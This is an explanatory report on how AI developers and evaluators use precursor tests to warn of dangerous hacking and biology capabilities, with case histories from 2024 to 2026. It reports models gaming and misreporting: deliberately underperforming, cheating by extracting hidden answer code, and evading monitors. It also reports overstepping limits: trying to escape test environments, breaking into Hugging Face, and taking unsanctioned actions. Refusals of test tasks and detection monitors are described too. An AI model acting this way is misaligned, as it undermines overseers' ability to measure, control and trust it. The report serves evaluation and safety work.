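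The uncertainty around that figure matters more for a warning system than the figure itself. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at a recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to bracket the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

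The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Developers can therefore trust the estimated pace of progress more than the estimated horizon, but an alert set at a fixed horizon depends on the latter. A factor of 2.3 is a bit over one doubling, so such an error could shift an alert by about four months.

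On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next version of METR's task set, which includes far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR also added tasks that are hard because they require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but people have to grade the results, so METR can't run them as cheaply or as often as automatically scored tasks.

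### What saturation does to a warning

When every new model passes a precursor test, the test always triggers an alert, and the developer can no longer use it to rule out danger. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the threshold capability, and the test flags every model that has the capability and 98% of those that don't. An alert then raises the chance to only 10.2%.

If the hardest tasks in a series are about as hard as the real attack, a perfect score is strong evidence that the danger has arrived. If they are much easier, the model could be anywhere from the top of the series to far beyond the threshold. Most public hacking tests seem to be much easier than real attacks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something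 dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents had nonetheless passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human help.

A saturated test can also give false reassurance. If scores rise from 99% to 100%, a manager could conclude that the new model is no more dangerous than the last. Once a test has saturated, developers have to rely on expert judgement or add safeguards as a precaution.

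### The cost of a longer series

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, and the forum post on METR's suite includes a request for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 40 hours each, with four people attempting each one, the attempts alone would take about 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, making the longest tasks four times as long keeps a suite useful for only about seven more months. Testers can save money by having experts estimate the times, but then the measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, where the alert matters most.

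Anthropic has entered Claude in hacking competitions for people, which are a cheaper source of long tasks. Anthropic says these competitions typically last several days and let it compare Claude directly with students and professionals. But the organisers usually set new problems each time, which makes it hard to compare one model with the next.

Simulated networks test whether a model can combine its skills, but many have no active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding them, which would make the tests harder and more realistic but more expensive to build. Stronger models also need stronger containment. Slater said Armadin's agents had tried to escape their test environment using keys they had access to.

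For biology, the hardest test is a trial with human volunteers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps.

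The laboratory trial is better evidence about the threat, because an attacker has to make something, not just describe it. It does not prove that the models gave no help, since a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, especially if few people finish in either group. It is also slow. It used models from mid-2025, and developers had released several stronger ones by the time CSIS cited it a year later.

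## What transcripts show about failed precursor tasks

A failure on a precursor task is reassuring only if the model lacked the skill. The score doesn't show why a model failed, so reviewers look for the reason in the transcript, which records the model's instructions, its commands, the tools' output and often its reasoning. Published reviews have found many failures that had little to do with skill.

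In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily testers could fix them:

- A real failure has no obvious remedy. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or lose track of information from earlier in the task.
- A spurious failure has little to do with underlying ability, and a simple fix would prevent it on almost any task. Bugs always count as spurious, and so do refusals on ethical grounds.
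- A tradeoff has an easy fix on this task that might do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but hurrying it could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Incidental hurdles cause spurious failures. Bad habits are harder to classify than bugs. For bad habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model usually errs in the same direction. A failure is probably spurious if the model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, and probably real if it misjudges their difficulty in both directions. METR called these categories reasoned guesses and had not tested them.

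### Broken tasks and missing tools

The clearest count of faulty tasks comes from a harmless benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles customer service for an airline. They found faults in 25. In nine, the official answer broke the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The score estimates how often an agent would succeed on a task five times out of five.)

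These figures imply that the agents averaged under 2% on the faulty half, so even an excellent agent could hardly have scored much above 50% on the full set. However, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost no agent passed, so they were less likely to notice faults that made a task too easy. Deciding whether a task is faulty also takes some judgement. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

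Hacking tests have similar problems. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised performance on one such test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in METR's tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had to leave out results from one of its scaffolds because a major bug was discovered only after the runs had finished.

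In November 2025, METR read failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some tasks in the suite had unclear instructions or required something the agent didn't have. Removing the seven tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. But only the corrected estimate would have triggered an alert set at three hours.

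Developers can catch many of these faults by having a person solve each task, using the agent's tools and under its restrictions, before any model tries it. METR's guidelines mention websites that block visitors who behave like bots, and background information that people use without noticing but an agent can't access. A task with either problem could pass a human check and still be impossible for the model.

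### Refusals, giving up and running out of tokens

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve those puzzles.

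Other models tried for a while and then gave up, declaring the puzzle impossible, asking the user for help or writing instructions for the user to carry out. On ten puzzles that no model solved, such messages made up 20% to 60% of what three of the models wrote. UK AISI had told every model to use a tool at each turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. The review shows that many attempts were uninformative. It did not test whether different prompts would have helped, so it does not show how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded.

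Keyword searches can miss refusals. When a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, read some of its transcripts and found agents calling key steps "too dangerous". They searched for phrases such as "sorry", but models refused in too many ways for this to catch them all. They then had a language model sort transcripts by type of refusal, and its labels matched a researcher's in 99% of 400 samples. They also had to widen their definition of refusal, because some agents abandoned puzzles by claiming that they had no solution or the test environment was broken. Such a claim may be true, so reviewers need to check the environment before counting it as a refusal.

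The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual remedy, which is to test versions of a model that have weaker safety training and are kept only for testing. Developers do this because attackers may get past the restrictions on the released model. Some developers also train these versions further on the dangerous skill. A failure by such a version is better evidence that the skill is missing than a failure by the released model.

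Token limits can also end a run before the model has shown what it can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of simulated cyberattacks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the token count, up to 50 million tokens. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million for its puzzles. But METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens when it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million per attempt. No single generous limit suits every task, but testers can check how many failed runs ended because the tokens ran out.

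A task can also depend on a trick that has little to do with the skill being tested, as Apollo Research suspected of its hardest precursor tasks. Testers can reveal the trick in a hint and see whether the model can do the rest of the task. This works only if the trick is not part of the skill being tested.

### How much elicitation adds

Some failures disappear when developers train a model to follow instructions and use tools. METR (2024) measured this effect on 195 fairly easy tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 succeeded on 5% before any such training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. A developer that tested GPT-4 only before this training could therefore have underestimated its capabilities by about one model generation.

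METR's own improvements added less. Better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step brought the score to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a well-trained model has less hidden ability left, though METR could try only a few techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. A better scaffold can still add far more on some types of task, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on software vulnerabilities.

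Testers can also lower a score by accident. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold running the same model. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three reports covered some items less well than others, including a full list of elicitation conditions.

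### Models that suspect a test

Models can often tell that they are being tested. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise one of METR's tasks relatively easily. In June 2026, METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Testers sometimes reveal the test themselves. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, where error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Developers now treat the problem as part of a safety assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance in a section of its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

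A model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best, so suspicion alone doesn't explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often any behaviour appears in both passed and failed runs. If models voice suspicion equally often in both, suspicion is probably not the main cause of the failures. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the hardest tasks may also be the most artificial.

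Deliberate underperformance is rarer in the published reviews but harder to rule out. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research in which o3 deliberately answered science questions wrongly after reasoning that a high score would count against it. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken the first case for ignorance and would not have known that o3 had considered underperforming in the second.

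METR looked for this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning, both with an automated monitor and by reading transcripts itself. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers rejected all seven flags. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR called its evidence weak. METR also relied on the model's scores being in line with other benchmarks, and on OpenAI's unverified assurance that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning.

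Transcripts can show why a model failed only if the model writes down its reasons. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Further training is a partial remedy because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. If a model's score jumps after training on a few examples, its earlier failures were not good evidence that it lacked the skill. METR also suggests trying the whole testing procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability, to see whether testers can recover it.

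### Dropping, repairing or counting a spurious failure

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and sets the alert threshold at a pass rate of 45%. The model passes 20 and fails 40. Reviewers trace 14 of the failures to incidental hurdles, such as missing tools and refusals. The pass rate then depends on what the developer does with those 14 runs:

| Treatment of the 14 runs | Passes | Runs counted | Pass rate | Alert? |
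|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 20 | 60 | 33% | No |
| Drop them | 20 | 46 | 43% | No |
| Repair and rerun them, and 9 pass | 29 | 60 | 48% | Yes |
| Count them as passes | 34 | 60 | 57% | Yes |

Dropping the runs is neutral only if the model would have passed those 14 tasks as often as the other 46, which may not be true. Models may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and token limits cut off the longest ones, so dropping those runs can remove the tasks that matter most for a warning.

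Counting all 14 runs as passes gives an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the alert threshold were 60%, the model would still be below it, and the developer could skip the repairs. At 45%, seven successes among the 14 would be enough to set off the alert, so the developer has to repair the tasks and rerun them with the same number of attempts. For a warning system, it makes sense to treat the alert as active until the reruns are finished.

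Under METR's similar guidelines, testers who find a spurious failure should fix the fault and rerun the task, fix it partway through and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. If the score is significantly lower after testers remove or repeat runs, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test. METR also wants a written explanation of every failed run for an outside reviewer to check. This review is important because a developer that hopes to avoid an alert has a reason to call spurious failures real.

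Reading every transcript takes a lot of time. Many of UK AISI's ran to more than 10,000 words, or about 40 minutes each at 250 words a minute. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with near misses, with runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and with models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. UK AISI's free tool, Transect, helps reviewers decide what to read closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

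Language models can do some of the first sorting, but people need to check the results. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the faulty airline tasks, it caught 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 sound ones, so a developer that accepted its list unchecked would have thrown out almost half of the sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

### Passes without the skill

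A model can also pass a task without having the skill it tests, and reviewers who read only failed runs will miss this. METR called its own review of failed runs "highly biased" because correcting for faults in failures alone can only raise a score. In a warning system, this bias errs on the side of false alarms. But if a developer keeps getting false alarms, its managers may stop taking alerts seriously.

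Kirgis and colleagues collected several examples of spurious passes. Agents taking Cybench found the answers in articles on the web. Others, asked to fix a bug in a program, looked up the corrected version in the project's history. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the transcripts of successful runs that are suspiciously short. A model may also have memorised a solution from its training data, but under METR's guidelines, testers should have specific evidence of this, such as long word-for-word quotations, before they exclude a high score.

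Cheating can change a result as much as spurious failures do. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. When METR marked those 14 as failures, the model's time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

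| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these measurements robust and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend instead. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which explains the very wide interval. METR's standard method counts those runs as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. As with spurious failures, the better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task.

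Developers should still keep transcripts of the cheating runs. An agent that breaks into the hidden parts of a programming test has shown some of the skill that a hacking test is meant to detect, even though it has not shown that it can do the programming.

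## Did the warnings come first? Cyber and biological thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Since spring 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that a model had reached a warning level, or might have reached a threshold capability, in hacking or biology. The dates of these announcements let anyone check how much notice the warnings gave and whether safeguards were ready.

In many of these announcements, the company says only that it "cannot rule out" a threshold capability, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has it. Google DeepMind says it adds a safety margin to allow for the limits of its threat models and tests, and applies safeguards to any model that it can't show to be below a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The time between an alert and such an announcement is therefore a rough estimate of lead time. The true lead time is longer if the model still lacked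 the dangerous ability, and shorter if an earlier model already had it but weak elicitation failed to reveal it.

| Case | First warning | Threshold in doubt or reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by May 9, 2025 | Not ruled out for Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | About 17 months |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 1, 2025 | Not ruled out for the same model on the same day; ruled out by November 2025 | None |
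| Anthropic, biology | No separate alert level | Not ruled out for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not measurable |
| OpenAI, biology | Public notice, June 2025 | High safeguards for GPT-5, August 2025 | Two months at most |
| OpenAI, hacking | First model at High, February 2026 | Critical not ruled out for Astra on August 7, 2026; reached by September 1 | About six months |

Each company defines its own levels, so a long gap in one row and a short one in another don't show that one company's tests are better.

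### Seventeen months of a hacking alert at Google

Google DeepMind published its alert rule in May 2024, and a model first set off the hacking alert about a year later. Models improved quickly in the meantime. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 to completing half.

Google's tests showed a similar rise. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard puzzles in the key skills benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four. In a model card dated May 9, 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold. The company added safeguards and began testing for hacking more often.

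Five later rounds of testing all found the model in question below the CCL:

- In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also solved four hard puzzles, fewer than the six in the technical report on the Pro model. But Google DeepMind had made a few of the puzzles harder in between, and on the revised set Deep Think did better than the Pro models.
- In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, but none of the 13 new simulated attacks. It had found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11. Experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved those puzzles properly, and counted them.
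- In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a further increase in hacking ability. The model's Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power, did considerably worse once testers took the cost into account.
- In May and July 2026, the company ran extra hacking tests on two smaller models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Gemini 4 Argon solved all 12 simulated attacks in its test, while the previous generation had solved five. In October 2026, Google DeepMind concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

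The May 2025 alert clearly came first. It was also early by Google's own definition, since the company found no model at the critical capability level (CCL) in its next five assessments. The alert served its purpose by leading to 17 months of extra testing and work on safeguards, though a strict reader could call it a false alarm.

Google had used some of that time before Argon arrived. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes stronger protection against jailbreaks aimed at hacking or at biological and similar weapons. Cybersecurity defenders got Argon before its general release, as Riley (2026) reported on September 30 in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google's safety report on Argon also covers monitoring after launch, tests of the safeguards against jailbreaks, and a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. These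 steps suggest that Google was prepared, though they don't show how well the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

The alert was much less useful to Google for judging how close the threshold was. Every major model after Gemini 2.5 Pro set it off, and by November 2025 the puzzles behind it were almost saturated. The simulated attacks were more informative, because models went from solving none of them to solving all of them in about a year. The number of attacks fell from 13 to 12 during that time, so the tests may not have been identical. A perfect score also can't show how far past the threshold Argon might be.

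Google also changed the definition of the CCL during the 17 months. In August 2025, a model reached it if it could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. By November, a model had to give enough help with such attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The first definition measures the resources attackers need and the second measures harm, so a model could meet one and not the other. In August, Google also had a separate CCL for drastically cheaper attacks on weakly defended organisations, which the November results no longer list. A reader can't tell whether Argon would have met the August definitions, or whether an earlier model would have met the November one under better elicitation.

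### A biological alert that gave no notice

By contrast, Google's biological alert may have come no earlier than the capability it was meant to warn about. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in spring 2025. On August 1, Google announced in the same document that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL).

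Google uses multiple-choice biology questions as component precursors, and Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on all of these benchmarks. But the decision on the alert depended mainly on the model's general abilities and on the opinions of 15 experts, eight from inside Google and seven from outside.

The experts worked through scenarios in which someone with few resources attempts an attack, and estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but judged that at some stages the model helped substantially more than web searches did. Outside testing groups found that the model's answers were sometimes specific and usable, and sometimes contained errors that only an expert would notice.

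The experts were therefore judging the threshold capability itself. If the same people use the same scenarios to decide whether a model is close to a threshold and whether it has crossed it, both answers will tend to change at the same time. Google's hacking tests avoided this by using different tasks for the alert and the CCL decision.

Despite the lack of notice, Google had safeguards in place when it released Deep Think. It had filters, usage monitoring, a process for disabling abusive accounts, and red teams that tried to break these protections. Its security already met the level its framework required for this CCL, and an internal council reviewed the safety case before launch.

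By November 2025, Google had finished its analysis and decided that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. In the same report, it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, even though the newer model did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on planning cloning experiments, and showed no significant change on a difficult test of virology troubleshooting.

The definition had changed. Under the old one, the model had to significantly help a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers actors with low to medium resources and requires that the model's help in certain reference scenarios add expected harm at severe scale. Google says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm.

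Google also had some new evidence. Experts found Gemini 3 Pro's answers accurate but rarely new, and too vague for an inexperienced attacker to use. Outside testers thought the model would save time for people with training but would help others very little, and sometimes hinder them. Google had also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasonable grounds for lowering a risk estimate, and the company kept its safeguards. But anyone following only the alerts would have seen the warning disappear as the models improved.

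In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was again below the alert threshold. Google called the model's information on these weapons "highly accurate and actionable", although still not novel or complete enough at the critical stages. Three months earlier, it had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "occasionally actionable".

Google DeepMind then relied on that result in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and its July card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging both models unlikely to reach any CCL because Gemini 3.1 Pro had not. It ran extra tests only for hacking, where an alert was active. The judgement that Gemini 3.6 Flash was safe in biology therefore depended on tests of another model five months earlier. Gemini 3.6 Flash was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at some kinds of work, scoring 49% to its 12% on a benchmark of long software tasks. Google believed this progress did not extend to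 the dangers in its framework, and that may be right, since skill at programming is weak evidence of skill at virology.

If Google's initial concerns about Deep Think had been correct, the Gemini 2.5 models would have gone from below the alert threshold to the CCL within a few months, contradicting the assumption behind Google's safety buffer. In October 2026, Google assessed Argon separately against the weapons CCL and the newer, lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL), so the Argon findings don't continue the series that began in August 2025.

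### Anthropic's precautionary decision

Anthropic faced the same question about biology three months before Google did. Its policy required staff to show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold, and in May 2025 they could not. The company released the model under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision. Some were simple precursors, such as knowledge questions about biological weapons and parts of LAB-Bench. Others were longer virology tasks, questions combining text and images, and attempts to get past companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. The tests closest to the real threat were expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model could help people acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it was "unable to rule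 out" the level of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against.

Anthropic made this decision as a precaution, informed by tests, and did not claim that Opus 4 had the threshold capability. Scores on the easier tests, such as LAB-Bench, were already too close to saturation to rule much out, and results on the harder ones were too uncertain to settle the matter. In practice, the warning was that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule the capability out. Safeguards were ready on the day of release, but we can't tell from the decision how much time a precursor test would have given Anthropic to build them.

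Between May and August 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger biological safeguards for Opus 4, Google for Deep Think and OpenAI for GPT-5. The timing is some evidence that the tests were detecting a real change in the models' capabilities, though the three decisions were not fully independent. Anthropic and Google both used LAB-Bench and tests from the biosecurity group SecureBio, and a company may look careless if it releases a model without safeguards just after a competitor has added them.

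Anthropic then turned to the next level, ASL-4. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers' tests lists ASL-4 tests for models that could substantially accelerate advanced or state-scale biological research, including tests of creative biology and short computational tasks. The ASL-3 decision could serve as an early warning for ASL-4, just as OpenAI's High level can warn of Critical.

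The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic tracked the danger of hacking without a formal threshold, which makes its position harder to judge. The company's tests included 58 hacking puzzles in five areas, three simulated networks and 39 challenges from Cybench. Without a threshold, a company can report rising scores and add safeguards whenever it sees fit, but nobody can say whether its warning came in time.

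The question became more pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier frontier models and found significant improvement on multi-stage attacks. The institute, an outside body, had detected the kind of jump that an alert threshold is meant to flag.

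### OpenAI's notice in biology and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company warned publicly that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. By August it was treating GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry. Two months is not long enough to design safeguards from scratch, so the warning was useful mainly if the work was already well advanced. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High also doesn't establish that the model had the ability.

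In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in hacking. The level soon applied to ordinary products as well. In May, *GPT-5.5 Instant* became the first model in OpenAI's Instant series with High safeguards for both hacking and biology.

The next step came six months after the first. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days and from expert assessments. A model is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

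- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in later, more thorough testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. It also found and used two flaws that had not been public.

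Experts gave Astra harder targets. It found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

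These experiments come very close to the first condition, so the company did not have to infer the danger from an easier skill. It still had to use judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system. An expert who finds such flaws in two of the best-defended kinds of software can probably find them elsewhere, and the same is probably true of a model.

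If High counts as the warning for Critical, the warning came about six months ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Stelling and colleagues had pointed out in 2025 that the framework said little about security at Critical. When OpenAI raised the possibility of Critical on August 7, it was still introducing stricter isolation, protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It had to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI was ready to release Astra on September 3.

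OpenAI took the warning seriously enough to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also accepted some large burdens, including monitoring that takes up about 20% of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards to stop.

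OpenAI therefore also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that the company can't simply train a model to know less about attacks, because defenders and attackers often need the same knowledge and techniques. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses.

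### Break-ins during tests

Two incidents in July 2026 provide a way to check these ratings without relying on the companies' own scoring systems. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a test in which models develop exploits. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High, not Critical. So some of OpenAI's models compromised a real company several weeks before it first said that any model might be Critical.

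One break-in at one company falls well short of exploiting many well-protected critical systems, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the Critical threshold. It does show that models can do real damage below that threshold, where OpenAI's strictest rules don't apply. It also exposes a gap in OpenAI's rules, because the general requirement for High models concerned release, and the break-in happened in testing. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in, judging by tests it ran afterwards. Those safeguards did not cover the agents being tested, even though the warning had come five months earlier.

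OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

The other incident happened at the AI Security Institute, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic had no alert threshold for hacking that could have prompted the institute to review the model's internet access.

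Break-ins are a crude measure of ability because they also depend on how well the victim defended itself, what access the testers allowed and whether the model was inclined to leave its task. OpenAI tried to separate inclination from ability with "honeypot" tests, which gave models stuck on a very hard task a chance to attack the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests set up to resemble the benchmark. Astra never did, although it was the better hacker, so a developer that relied only on break-ins would have ranked the two models' hacking ability in the wrong order.

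### How far the record can be trusted

The companies that built the models made every judgement in the table. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, says OpenAI disclosed unusually well in the Astra case, including facts against its own interest. But the institute objects that OpenAI both set the "Critical" threshold and judged whether it had been met, and that nobody outside the company can say how the threshold compares with another developer's levels. It wants a public registry of models that have crossed significant thresholds, including the tests behind each decision.

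A company has a reason to avoid declaring that its model has reached a threshold, since the declaration can delay a release and restrict what customers may do. But it may also benefit somewhat from announcing that its model is exceptionally powerful. The published cases show that companies sometimes declare thresholds to their own disadvantage. They can't show how often a company saw similar evidence and did not declare one, because such a case would not appear in the record.

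There are also very few cases. Astra is the only model in the table whose developer says it reached the threshold. In biology, Google withdrew its concern about Deep Think, while Anthropic and OpenAI acted as a precaution. If none of those models had the threshold capability, the lead time in biology has not ended, so its length is still unknown.

The warnings for hacking came about six and 17 months before the thresholds, while those for biology came two months before or less. One likely reason is that computers can score hacking tasks automatically, so developers can build an easy set of tasks for the alert and a harder set for the threshold. In biology, developers often have to ask experts how much a model would help an attacker, and they use the answer for both the alert and the threshold. But with only five cases, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and two of the three developers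 have declared alerts or thresholds for hacking that mean quite different things.

Future declarations may concern models that are harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers push Astra to evade its monitors, it can deliberately underperform without being detected. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI got these results by instructing the model to hide, and found Astra less likely overall to break security rules. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it is below a threshold than the same score was in 2025.

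## Warnings for automated AI research and loss of human control

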